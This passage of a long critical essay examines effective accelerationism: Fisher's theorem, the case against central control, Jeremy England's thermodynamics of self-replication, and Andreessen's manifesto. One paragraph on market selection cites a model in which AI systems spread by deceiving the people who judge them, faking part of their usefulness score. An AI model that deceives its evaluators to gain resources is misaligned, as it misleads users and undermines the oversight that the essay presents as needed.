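In a footnote, Verdon and Bayeslord say that viewing capitalism as intelligence was "something that Nick Land would emphasize" in his "original founding text for accelerationism". They don't name the text, though "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown" both fit. They also use his phrase "technocapital singularity" for the limit the process is heading towards.

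Verdon's claim about growth is milder than Land's. Land's thresholds, each arriving in half the time of the one before, required growth to become infinite in 2012. Verdon told Fridman that he doesn't expect growth to become infinite on any date, and that he sees "just one big exponential", with physical limits keeping its speed in check. Verdon's view is more plausible, but it gives up Land's reason for thinking that politics can't keep up.

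Unlike the later Land, Verdon also gives people reasons to welcome the process, such as prosperity, longer lives, settling other planets and the beauty of consciousness. These are ordinary human values, and most people would accept some of them. Anyone who does can ask whether the fastest possible growth is the best way to achieve them.

### Leaving biology behind

Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They contrast this with transhumanism, which seeks to improve human beings through technology. Some people in the movement, including Beff Jezos, consider themselves post-humanists and want machines to carry consciousness to the stars.

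Their practical reason is that most free energy lies outside the solar system, where human bodies can't easily go. That is a good argument for building some minds that can travel there, but not for people on Earth to make way for them.

Verdon and Bayeslord also argue that if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots, humans would never have evolved. This is true, and people are entitled to be glad that humans evolved, but it shows only that the offshoot benefited. A Neanderthal who knew what was coming would have had little reason to celebrate the spread of modern humans. They also expect future generations to see a human-centred view of intelligence the way people now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But the discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun didn't show that its inhabitants matter any less.

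By late 2023 Verdon was more reassuring. He told Fridman that in the most likely future, people augment themselves with AI and exist alongside AI with no tie to biology. When Fridman raised Dan Hendrycks's warning that selection favours AIs over humans, Verdon answered that people already do the selecting, because developers keep running the AI systems that customers find useful. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs.

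Dogs became friendly because people decided which ones bred, so the analogy supports having people continue to decide which AI systems spread. It is no reason for optimism about a future in which machines choose, buy and design other machines, and Verdon says elsewhere in the interview that civilisation will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest.

### Fisher's theorem

Verdon and Bayeslord base their preference for markets on a theorem that the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. They conclude that a civilisation must maintain variance to remain adaptable, and that regulators tend to suppress it.

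If each group in a population grows at a fixed rate, the theorem is exact and easy to prove. John Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, starts from the way a group's share of the population changes. If p is the share, f the group's growth rate and m the average growth rate of the whole population, then

rate of change of p = p × (f − m).

A group's share p changes at the rate p × (f − m), where f is the group's growth rate and m is the average, so groups that grow faster than average gain share. Average growth therefore changes at a rate equal to the sum of f × p × (f − m) over all groups. The terms m × p × (f − m) add up to zero, so subtracting them leaves the sum of p × (f − m)², which is the variance in growth rates.

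If firms growing at 1% and firms growing at 3% have equal shares, average growth is 2%. Each group is one percentage point from the average, so the variance is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Average growth therefore rises by 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, a year. If a third group of the same size grows at 9%, the average is 4.33%, the variance is about 0.00116, and average growth rises by about 0.12 percentage points a year, nearly twelve times as fast.

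This supports part of Verdon and Bayeslord's argument. A regulator who kept the 9% firms out because they were unprecedented would give up most of the gain. But the theorem also applies to the rest of the story.

| Years | Share of 1% firms | Share of 3% firms | Share of 9% firms | Average growth | Yearly rise in average growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.33% | 0.116 |
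| 50 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% | 8.58% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 8.98% | 0.001 |

Average growth rises because the slower firms' share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing. If people run the firms growing at 1%, they lose nearly all their share of the economy even though Fisher's theorem holds perfectly. The theorem concerns how fast things multiply, so it applies whether the firms growing at 9% make medicines or slot machines.

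The last column also shows that selection uses up the variance it depends on. According to *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018), selection ends when the fittest type has taken over and the variance has fallen to zero. Free competition among fixed types therefore removes the variance that Verdon and Bayeslord want it to maintain, and average growth in the example can never pass 9%.

The process needs a supply of new types to keep going, which Fisher's theorem does not cover. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) explains that when offspring differ from their parents, the change in average fitness is the contribution from variance plus a second term, which measures how much fitter or less fit the offspring are than their parents. In living things this term is usually negative, because most mutations do harm. That harm can outweigh faster copying.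 A type that triples every round but spoils half its copies will lose to one that doubles and spoils a tenth, since the first leaves 1.5 good copies and the second 1.8.

Harris then considers AI systems that design their successors, which is closer to what accelerationists have in mind. The changes they make can be large and all in one direction, so fitness need not rise and may even fall towards zero. Harris proves that fitness reaches the highest available level, but only by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

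The theorem is exact for growth at each instant. For growth measured over whole generations, *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) gives the rise in average growth as the variance divided by the average growth factor. With yearly growth at 1% and 3%, this correction lowers the rise from 0.01 to 0.0098 percentage points, which does not affect the argument about firms.

The assumption that growth rates stay fixed matters much more. Baez shows that when a group's fitness depends on what the others are doing, the variance accounts for only part of the change in average fitness. Suppose the fish farmers' more profitable methods spread. Each time ten of the thousand farmers switch off their filters, they save $300 each, which adds $3 to the average farmer's income. This $3 is Fisher's variance term. But their waste takes $10 from everyone, so the average falls by $7, even though the polluters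 always earn more than their neighbours and gain share.

Baez concludes that variance "may not cause 'progress'" but does cause change. He proves a more general result, that variance determines how fast the make-up of a population shifts, even if the growth rates keep changing. Verdon and Bayeslord could use this version, since variety does make a society quicker to change, which is useful when circumstances change. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the winners are doing.

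### Why central control fails

Verdon and Bayeslord have an argument about information that makes a better case against central control than the one they draw from Fisher, and it doesn't require any view about the universe.

Officials see only part of an economy, and reports lose detail on their way up a hierarchy. Officials must also rely on models simple enough for people to understand, which usually capture the first effect of a new rule and perhaps the second. Verdon and Bayeslord argue that even total surveillance wouldn't help much, because society is too complicated for such models.

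Verdon adds that small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems. If a forecast starts with an error of 0.1% that doubles every month, then after ten months the error is as large as the quantity being forecast. Measuring ten times more accurately at the start delays this by only a little over three months.

Verdon also argues that central control has single points of failure, because a few corrupt or mistaken people at the top of a hierarchy can damage everything below them. His example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and the company nearly fell apart. He contrasts central control with quantum computers, whose parts are so easily disturbed that engineers spread each piece of information over many of them, so damage to one part does not destroy the information.

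Competing firms can try many things at once. If each attempt at a new technology has a 10% chance of working, ten independent firms have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A ministry making a single attempt would have to be more than six times as likely to succeed as a typical firm to match them. When a firm fails, its investors lose their money, but everyone else can carry on.

This is a strong argument against letting officials choose which technologies should win, and against freezing an industry in its present form. It is much weaker against safety rules, because setting a limit takes far less knowledge than making a plan. An engineer can put a weight limit on a bridge without predicting who will drive across it or why.

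The argument from many attempts also reverses when a single failure can hurt everyone. If a hundred laboratories each have a 1% chance of releasing something that spreads out of control, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Variety helps when society can keep the best result without having to live with the worst. Verdon's comparison with quantum computers has a similar limit, which he explains elsewhere in the interview. Spreading information over more parts helps only if each part is reliable enough. Otherwise, error correction adds more errors than it removes.

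Verdon supports some safeguards. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that independent auditors would appear because customers would want proof of reliability. Liability is a good rule for most products, though it needs a state and courts to enforce it. It works badly for very large harms. A firm worth $1 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on other people, but its own expected loss is only $10 million because it can't pay more than it is worth.

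He also expects the market to select AI systems that are safe and do what their users want. Customers avoid products that fail them, but they are worse at noticing products that fool them or harm other people. In Harris's simple model, if an AI gains resources both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, selection favours both traits. If customers score one system at 8 for real usefulness and another at 10 because it is worth 7 and fakes the other 3, the second will spread. Harris suggests giving out resources according to objective tests instead of human judgement, which would be a form of control over what gets selected. The AI systems in the model neither communicate nor adapt to how people behave, but adding these abilities seems unlikely to make deception less of a problem.

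The risk Verdon takes most seriously is that a cartel of large AI companies and the government will deny everyone else access to the technology. He points out that people with too much power have often done terrible things, and that established firms can write safety rules to keep out competitors. Both points are right, and any proposal to license AI developers ought to answer them. But he also complains that Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, that one company in Taiwan makes most of them, and that one other company makes the machines needed to produce them. That concentration developed under the competition he wants to protect. He hopes that new designs, such as those from his company Extropic, will break it up, which would increase variety and also benefit him commercially.

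Markets may therefore need outside help, such as a law against monopolies, to stay competitive. In another footnote, Verdon and Bayeslord look forward to an archipelago of "network states", new communities governed largely by code that would compete for members. Like Land's fragmented world, the archipelago would need a way to stop the most successful states from absorbing the others.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes accelerationists for wanting an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology. The system's age is a weak objection, since courts are older still. The stronger part of the criticism is that the movement's faith in markets is more worrying than its faith in technology. Verdon's points about information justify some trust in markets, but not trusting them to handle damage that nobody has to pay for.

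### Will conscious machines win?

Verdon and Bayeslord value consciousness, so they need an answer to Bostrom's fear of a thriving economy with no conscious beings in it. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean a being that behaves intelligently but feels nothing. Verdon and Bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, because it will be "at a thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious forms.

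The only possible support for this in the notes comes earlier in the list, where Verdon and Bayeslord "posit" that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature. If that is true, there can be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious machines to outcompete. Otherwise, the notes give no reason to think that being conscious helps a machine win.

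A defender could argue from evolution that natural selection might have produced consciousness in animals because it helps them combine information and make decisions. That is a reasonable guess, but what helped animals may not help machines.

Even a small disadvantage would be enough for unconscious machines to displace conscious ones. If unconscious machines grew just 0.1 percentage points a year faster, conscious machines would fall from half of a population to 1% in about 4,600 years, a short time for a movement that plans to settle other stars. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so people might not notice the decline. Before speeding up, people who want to spread the "light of consciousness" ought to make it one of their first priorities to find out whether consciousness is a disadvantage, but the notes treat the question as settled in one sentence.

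### If the universe favours it, why does it need help?

Verdon told Fridman that thermodynamics is like gravity in that people must obey it whether or not they believe in it. But gravity doesn't need a movement to help it, while Verdon and Bayeslord say both that the universe exponentially favours growing civilisations and that e/acc must help the process along because its opponents might slow it down.

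Verdon's reply is the best an accelerationist can give. He calls his claim "a statistical statement about the future" and says that civilisation isn't on "stiff rails". Physics could then fix the general direction while people determine the speed, just as a gas spreads through a room whatever anyone does, but spreads faster if someone opens a door.

It also explains how Verdon can say that nobody can forecast the future of a chaotic society and yet be confident about where it is going. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the pressure of the gas is easy to predict. Verdon would need to show that growth is like pressure, a reliable result of countless small events, and that a few large decisions can't change it.

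But if only the speed can be changed, the case for haste has to rest on the harm done by delay. Verdon argues for speed out of responsibility to the many future people a larger civilisation could support. If such a civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would take away one part in a hundred million of that time. The delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of losing that future by more than this. People alive now have a stronger claim to speed, because some of them will die of diseases that better technology could cure, but that is a reason to develop good medicine quickly, not everything.

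The speed of change can also affect where civilisation ends up. Verdon and Bayeslord seem to accept that civilisation can go wrong, since they warn that trying to keep humanity in its present state would be a "recipe for catastrophic failure". If preserving the present could lead to catastrophe, they can't rule out that acceleration could too by saying that the direction is fixed.

Another possible reply is that growing civilisations will fill the universe whether or not we help, but ours will be among them only if it grows. Verdon says something like this when he describes the choice as "grow or die", and when he says we should maximise our "mutual information with the future", meaning that the future should carry as much of our imprint as possible. This reply removes the puzzle about inevitability and makes e/acc advice about survival.

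It then matters who "we" are. If "we" means human beings, being replaced by machines counts as dying, however fast the machines grow, and e/acc can't be indifferent to biology. If "we" means intelligence of any kind, it would flourish somewhere without our help, according to Verdon's own physics.

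## Does physics favour growth? Jeremy England's work on dissipation

The founders of e/acc took their physics from Jeremy England, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he wrote the papers they rely on. In 2013 he published a formula for the least heat that anything must release to copy itself. In 2016 he and two colleagues published a formula for how likely matter is to reach a given arrangement while an outside source keeps feeding it energy. Dissipation, the conversion of usable energy into waste heat, is a requirement for copying in the 2013 formula. In the 2016 formula it can make an outcome more likely, but three other influences can outweigh it.

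### Heat baths, driving forces and macrostates

England uses "free energy" in its thermodynamic sense, as the e/acc notes do. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the same words for something else, a statistical measure of roughly how badly a brain's model of the world predicts what its senses pick up. Friston's theory plays no part in England's papers, which rely on three other terms:

- A heat bath is a set of surroundings so large that it can absorb heat without getting warmer, as the sea does around a fish.
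- A driving force is an outside influence that does work on a system, such as a hand shaking a jar or an electric field that keeps switching direction. Sunlight drives a plant.
- A macrostate is a group of arrangements that share some feature a person can observe, such as "two living bacteria in the flask". Each exact arrangement of the atoms is a microstate, and one macrostate covers an enormous number of them.

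In the preprint *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) imagines showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement of the atoms in a system and asking how many healthy bacteria each one contains. The answers group the arrangements into macrostates, but the atoms obey the same laws whatever the answers are. A "greater and smarter" civilisation would also be a macrostate, so anyone who wanted to calculate its chances would first have to choose which arrangements of atoms count as such a civilisation.

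### The Crooks relation

A film of two billiard balls colliding looks normal in reverse, but a film of an egg breaking does not. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks gave an exact measure of the difference. Suppose a system in contact with a heat bath follows one particular path, with every particle's movement specified. Then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q / kT)

P(forward) is the probability of that path, given where it starts. P(reverse) is the probability of the same movements in the opposite order, if the system starts at the end of the path with every velocity reversed and the driving force runs backwards. Q is the heat that the forward path releases into the bath, T is the bath's temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Each extra kT of heat multiplies the ratio of P(forward) to P(reverse) by e, about 2.7. When a cell breaks down one molecule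 of its fuel, ATP, it dissipates about 20 kT, which makes the reverse roughly 485 million times less probable.

The relation compares the probability of a path with that of its reverse, not the probabilities of two different futures. A process that releases a lot of heat is therefore hard to undo, but it isn't necessarily likely to happen. Forest fires, for example, are practically irreversible, but most forests aren't burning.

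### The least heat that copying can release

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the relation from single paths to macrostates and applied it to copying. He compared a system that contains one replicator (anything that makes copies of itself) and its raw materials with a system that contains two replicators. Call g the rate at which a replicator makes copies, and δ the rate at which a new copy falls back into the exact materials it came from. England's bound is

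ln(g / δ) ≤ q / kT + Δs

where q is the heat that one act of copying releases and Δs is the change in internal entropy, meaning the entropy of the replicator and its materials, in units of k. In words, the logarithm of the growth rate over the decay rate is at most the heat released divided by temperature, plus the internal entropy change. If a replicator makes copies 100 times as fast as they fall back, and internal entropy stays the same, each copy must release at least 4.6 kT. As *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out, the minimum falls to zero only when growth equals decay and the population stands still.

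England applied the bound to a strand of RNA that researchers had evolved in the laboratory to copy itself quickly. Each copy requires one new chemical bond. He then asked what would happen if DNA, which lasts much longer in water, copied itself at the same speed.

| | RNA | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double | 1 hour | 1 hour (assumed) |
| Half-life in water | 4 years | 30 million years |
| Growth rate ÷ decay rate | about 35,000 | about 260 billion |
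| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 10.5 | 26.3 |
| England's minimum heat (kilocalories per mole) | 7 | 16 |
| Heat the reaction releases (kilocalories per mole) | about 10 | about 10 |

The RNA reaction releases more heat than the minimum, so the bound allows it. The DNA version would have to release 16 kilocalories but can release only about 10, so it is thermodynamically impossible at that speed. England finds this interesting because other researchers had already argued, on different grounds, that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

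Living cells copy DNA far faster than this, at about 1,000 base pairs a second. England explains that cells spend extra fuel clamping the copying enzyme to the strand, and that the enzyme also makes the reverse reaction easier, which changes the ratio in the bound.

None of this means that physics favours copying. England notes that his result is closely related to one by the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing a bit of information must release at least a small, fixed amount of heat. Landauer's result doesn't imply that physics favours erasing information, either.

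The bound does set a speed limit, since a replicator that releases more heat is allowed to grow faster. But the limit can be far above the actual speed. By the arithmetic in the table, the RNA strand could double about every ten seconds on the same 10 kilocalories, though it took an hour. England similarly remarks that thermodynamics might allow the gut bacterium *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same amount of heat, and he expects that the slow steps in its chemistry limit its growth.

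For *E. coli*, England needed the probability that a newly made cell would turn back into the nutrients it was made from. He instead estimated the probability of an event he judged more likely, in which water breaks all of the roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds in the cell's proteins. This put the probability of reversing a cell division at no more than e^(−67,000,000,000), a decimal point followed by about 29 billion zeros. The resulting minimum was 42 kT of heat for each peptide bond, before a small allowance for internal entropy. The bacterium releases 220 kT per bond, a little over five times as much. In the 2012 preprint, a cruder estimate of the same probability had given a minimum of 75 kT, so the bacterium's heat was less than three times the minimum. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on how one estimates this probability.

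A replicator's maximum growth rate rises with its decay rate as well as with the heat it releases. Suppose a replicator releases enough heat for its replication rate, g, to be at most 100 times its decay rate, δ. If its copies decay at 1% a day, the population can grow by at most 99% a day. If they decay at 10% a day, the limit is 990% a day for the same heat per copy. England suggests that a replicator could reduce the minimum heat it must release to grow at a given rate by using parts that wear out sooner. Anyone who treats the bound as a guide to what we should do would therefore have to recommend less durable construction as well as heavy energy use.

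### Kolchinsky's objection

England's bound is disputed even as a minimum on the dissipation that growth requires. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no real replicator can have the two rates that England's formula compares.

A catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, so if a molecule X turns a raw material A into another X, it can also turn another X back into A when the two meet. Each X's chance of decaying this way rises in proportion to the number of Xs, whereas England's δ is a fixed decay rate for each replicator.

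Kolchinsky shows that assuming a fixed rate leads to a contradiction. Under that assumption, each new replicator in a population of n must produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. The ln n term adds 13.8 to the minimum for a population of a million and 27.6 for a population of a trillion. The minimum rises without limit as the population grows, but making one more molecule of the same kind produces a definite, finite amount of entropy, so the assumption must be wrong.

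Real replicators mostly break down into waste, not back into their raw materials. This decay can happen at a fixed rate, but it is a separate chemical process from copying, and no general law connects the speeds of separate processes.

England knew that his decay figures came from a process other than the reverse of copying. For RNA he used the rate at which water breaks the strand, assuming that true reversal was slower still. Kolchinsky replies that true reversal needs pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, and that with enough of it in the solution the strand can come apart at one unit a minute, whereas breakage by water takes four years. For *E. coli*, biologists have measured how often cells die, about five times in every 10,000 generations. At that rate, the bound requires each new bacterium to release at least 7.6 kT of heat. This is less than half of what one molecule of ATP supplies,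 and the heat actually released is more than 40 billion times the bound.

I think this rules out using the bound as a general law of growth. It doesn't affect the Crooks relation or England's extension of it to macrostates, which Kolchinsky uses himself. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) also derived England's basic relation in a different way, with particles that move without any randomness.

Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, raise the simpler difficulty that a living thing gives off heat just by staying alive, so a model of copying alone may miss much of that heat. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts without reproducing.

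### Which future is more likely?

The 2016 paper comes closer to what e/acc needs, because it does compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider driven matter that starts in one macrostate and might, after a set time, be in either of two others. Call these A and B. The ratio of their probabilities depends on four quantities:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = −ΔD + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

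Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

- D is distance from equilibrium. It measures how far an outcome lies from the state that the matter would settle into if it had only the heat bath for company. Being further away counts against an outcome. Hot coffee cools, and dead wood rots.
- R is ease of reversal, the logarithm of the probability of getting back to the start in the same time. Oddly, being easier to undo counts in favour. A low pass between two valleys makes the walk easier in both directions, so places that are easy to return from also tend to be easy to reach.
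- Ψ (psi) is average dissipation, the work that the matter absorbs from the driving force and releases as heat on the way to the outcome. It counts in favour.
- Φ (phi) measures how much that dissipation fluctuates from one path to another. It counts against.

(In the 2014 preprint by Perunov, Marsland and England, also called *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, internal entropy takes the place of distance from equilibrium.)

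If A dissipates 5 units of kT more than B and the other three quantities are equal, A is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as B. This sort of result is behind the e/acc claim that futures with more dissipation are exponentially more likely. But if A is also 3 units further from equilibrium and 4 units harder to reverse, the total is 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, and B is about seven times as likely as A.

Other things are hard to hold equal in the cases that interest accelerationists. An elaborate structure is usually further from equilibrium than a simple one and takes more difficult steps to reach. A galactic civilisation and a dead planet differ in all four quantities, and nobody can calculate any of them.

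Fluctuations can also cancel much of the effect of average dissipation. Suppose every path to A releases exactly 5 units, while half the paths to B release nothing and the other half release 20, an average of 10. Ψ − Φ is 5 for A and only 0.7 for B, so A gets the larger boost despite having half the average dissipation. Perunov and his co-authors say in the preprint that driven matter should not be expected to maximise average dissipation alone. They add that much of the heat in a driven system can come from cycles that return it to where it started, and this heat does not help the system reach a new state.

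Ψ counts only the heat released *on the way* to an outcome. A singer can break a wine glass by holding the note at which it naturally vibrates. The glass absorbs a lot of energy from the sound just before it shatters, but the fragments absorb very little. Heavy dissipation helped to produce a state that dissipates less. A civilisation that grew by burning a lot of fuel might likewise end up using little, or collapse, and Ψ would be large in both cases.

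Perunov and his colleagues argue that even groups of arrangements that are equally large and equally easy to reach will differ widely in how reliably they dissipate. The likely outcomes should then look as if someone had picked them for reliable dissipation, because matter responds to a driving force as a child's swing responds to pushes, absorbing much more energy when the timing is right. Driven matter might therefore come to fit the rhythm of whatever drives it, without copying, inheritance or natural selection. This proposal, known as dissipative adaptation, is interesting, but it describes a tendency that the other influences may overpower.

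### A hopping particle and a soup of chemicals

The simplest test in the preprint has one particle and three hollows in a row. The particle starts in the middle hollow, with a barrier of 10 kT on each side, and heat occasionally pushes it over one of them. Left alone, it is equally likely to go either way.

Now a driving force makes the left-hand hollow and the left-hand barrier quickly rise and fall together, by 5 kT each way. Climbing out of either outer hollow still always takes 10 kT, so jumps back to the middle are equally easy from both sides. But the climb from the middle to the left is sometimes only 5 kT. At that moment a jump to the left is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as a jump to the right, and over the whole cycle it is about 27 times as likely. A particle that jumps left at that moment lands in a hollow 5 kT lower than the middle and releases the difference as heat, while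 a jump to the right releases none. The extra 5 kT of heat matches the factor of e^5 in probability, as the formula requires.

In a variation, two routes lead into the same hollow, and a jump releases heat along one and absorbs the same amount along the other. Average dissipation is zero however strong the driving is. Raising the barriers and strengthening the driving together increases the fluctuations and makes jumps rarer. The 2016 paper also considers a population of two types of replicator that grow exponentially, and finds a similar link between the likelihood of an outcome and the dissipation that led up to it.

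England's group then studied more complicated systems. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a mixture of chemicals linked by random reactions. The environment could drive some of the reactions strongly, but only at rare combinations of concentrations. Over long runs, the mixtures tended to reach those combinations. The same year, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that formed and broke bonds while a regular force shook them. Over time, the particles formed structures that naturally vibrated at the force's frequency, and the extra energy these structures absorbed helped keep them stable.

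These results show that dissipative adaptation can happen in a computer model without anything resembling natural selection. They don't show how common it is outside such models, because the researchers chose how the force acted and which arrangements could draw energy from it. The structures became better matched to a particular source of energy, which isn't the same as becoming larger, more intelligent or more numerous.

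### A tree in sunlight

Popular accounts went further than the papers. The Nautilus article *Nostalgia Just Became a Law of Nature* compares the world's ecosystem to a giant solar panel and suggests, as one interpretation, that people exist because they reliably dissipate the Sun's energy.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, tests this kind of claim on a tree. In its thought experiment, a barrier around the tree and its soil lets light and heat through but no matter. The leaves store some of the sunlight's energy as sugar and lose the rest as heat. When the tree later burns the sugar, that energy becomes heat too. Without the tree, the light would fall on the soil and become heat directly.

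A square metre that absorbs 200 watts on average and passes it on at 15°C produces about 0.7 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, whether it is leaf or mud. Average dissipation therefore gives almost no reason to expect a tree. The other quantities count against a tree, because rotting matter is closer to equilibrium than living wood, and a seed that dies in the ground has gone through fewer steps that would need reversing than one that has grown into an oak.

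A dark forest does turn more sunlight into heat than pale sand, because it absorbs more light, but black paint would do the same. Ordinary natural selection explains the trees, and it doesn't require them to increase the total heat produced.

The same goes for the planet. Human beings use about 20 trillion watts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, so this adds about one part in six thousand to the heat that the planet would give off anyway. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but so much closer to the Sun that it receives roughly the same total sunlight, between about two-thirds and one and a half times as much depending on where it is in its orbit, and it turns that sunlight into heat without any life.

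The essay's author finds no mistake in England's derivation, and doubts only that it can predict anything about life on a planet. Finding out whether silicon-based life could arise on a world at 200°C would require studying the chemistry of silicon. Finding values for D and R requires the same study, so the formula saves no work. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a forecasting tool, but England's group mostly uses it to explain why simple driven systems organise themselves. In those systems, researchers can calculate the quantities or run simulations.

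### The universe as a whole

Verdon and Bayeslord write about the "will of the universe", but the 2016 result applies to a system with a heat bath and an outside source of work. The Earth has both, since the Sun supplies it with high-grade energy and cold space takes away the heat, and so does a pond struck by lightning. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of work, so the theory of driven matter doesn't apply to it. The ordinary second law of thermodynamics does, and under it the universe slowly uses up its free energy.

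Verdon could reply that his argument only needs to hold in the parts of the universe where stars supply energy. Those parts meet the conditions, but each has its own distance from equilibrium, barriers and driving force, and the theory gives no way to combine them into a single direction for history.

If the universe's aim were to produce entropy, life would be a poor way of achieving it, and a civilisation that shared the aim would do best to throw itself into a black hole. The essay bases this on the fact that black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars. A kilogram of sugar that feeds bacteria at body temperature produces about 4 × 10^27 units of entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The same kilogram dropped into a black hole as heavy as the Sun produces about 10^47, roughly 25 billion billion times as much.

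### Thermodynamics doesn't set the pace

Thermodynamics determines which changes can happen by themselves, but not how fast. Diamond should turn into graphite at ordinary pressures, yet diamonds last for generations. Petrol can sit in a can with air for years without burning. In both cases an energy barrier holds back the change, and the speed depends on how high the barrier is and whether something such as a spark or a catalyst helps the material over it.

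Even the RNA bound, taken at face value, allowed any doubling time longer than about ten seconds. An economy growing at 1% a year and one growing at 3% both release heat and obey the second law.

This matters for Verdon's best defence, which is that physics fixes the general direction of civilisation and people only affect its speed. When a system could end up in several states, the one it reaches in a given time depends on which barriers are low. A log can burn in an hour or rot over decades, but a carpenter who gets to it first can make it into a table that lasts for centuries. Changing the speeds of these processes therefore changes the outcome as well as its timing. In the 2016 formula, such barriers enter through ease of reversal, which counts equally with dissipation. In human affairs, the barriers are laws, treaties, prices and habits, and people can raise some and lower others.

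### Growth as an imperative, with a cap on heat

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, the 2026 paper that calls the growth of computing a physical imperative, bases that claim on older work by the chemist Ilya Prigogine rather than on England's. Prigogine studied structures that survive only by passing entropy to their surroundings, such as the rolling cells of liquid in a heated pan. The paper also appeals to the "constructal law", the idea that nature favours systems through which energy flows more easily. From these it concludes that open systems naturally evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy.

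Prigogine was describing what such structures need. A convection cell stops when the heat is turned off, but this doesn't mean that every heated liquid will form one, or that cells grow as large as they can. Perunov and his colleagues also avoid the word "maximise", because fluctuations and the other influences get in the way.

The paper's abstract is hard to reconcile with its imperative. It calls civilisation "exceedingly rare" and describes it as "actively fighting back the default settings of the cosmos", so civilisation can't also be the universe's normal tendency. A defender could say that living systems typically grow once they exist, even if they rarely arise. That is a more modest claim about organisms and societies, and many of both have stopped growing.

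Its practical advice is close to the opposite of e/acc's. The paper compares four paths for the Earth's output of waste heat. It expects that without AI, energy use would rise with the economy until the planet couldn't get rid of the heat. On an accelerationist path, people put all the savings from AI back into more computing and run as close to the planet's limit as they can. On an environmentalist path, they keep much of the savings and let total heat fall below today's level. The paper recommends a path between these two, where computing grows but total heat never rises above today's level.

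It rejects the accelerationist path because a system running at its limit has no slack, so a solar flare or a mistake in the climate models could push it past that limit. It also doesn't accept that a superintelligence would build in the right safety margin, since any margin would be based on known risks.

The worry about heat is partly justified. If energy use from fuels and nuclear power grew at 3% a year from today's 20 trillion watts, then in about 140 years the waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Its warming effect would be comparable to that of greenhouse gases today, and would add to theirs. Solar and wind power mostly avoid the problem because they use energy that would have become heat on Earth anyway.

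So in the paper, dissipation is something to limit, and the goal is to get as much intelligence as possible from each joule. This is far closer to England's 2013 reasoning than to the idea that we should dissipate energy.

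## Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and accelerationism in politics, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Marc Andreessen became a far better-known advocate of effective accelerationism than its pseudonymous founders. He co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) names Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land among the "patron saints" of his outlook, along with Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand.

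Andreessen leaves out the thermodynamics and argues mostly from economics. He wants growth because he thinks it makes people better off. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but only technology can sustain it forever because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He considers markets the best way to get technology because prices carry information that no central planner has. Since he believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", he thinks anything that slows markets or technology puts everything good at risk.

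### The machine that works for us

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", and credits Land with the term. In Land's essays of the 1990s, the loop between trade and technology ends by discarding human beings. Andreessen keeps the loop but believes it benefits people. "It serves us," he writes, and "All the machines work for us." He expects intelligent machines to augment people, who will then produce more and earn more.

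Andreessen also changes what selection acts on, writing that the techno-capital machine "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas". Ideas compete, the most productive ones win, and people buy the results. This is a mild form of selection by accelerationist standards, because a bad product can disappear without any human population shrinking.

The manifesto also turns selection into an argument about policy. A seller who displeases customers has to improve or close, whereas a monopoly or a ministry can carry on regardless. Anyone who overrides customers' choices therefore interferes with selection. Andreessen lists socialism, central planning and monopolies as enemies, along with much milder ideas such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk", which he describes as names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation.

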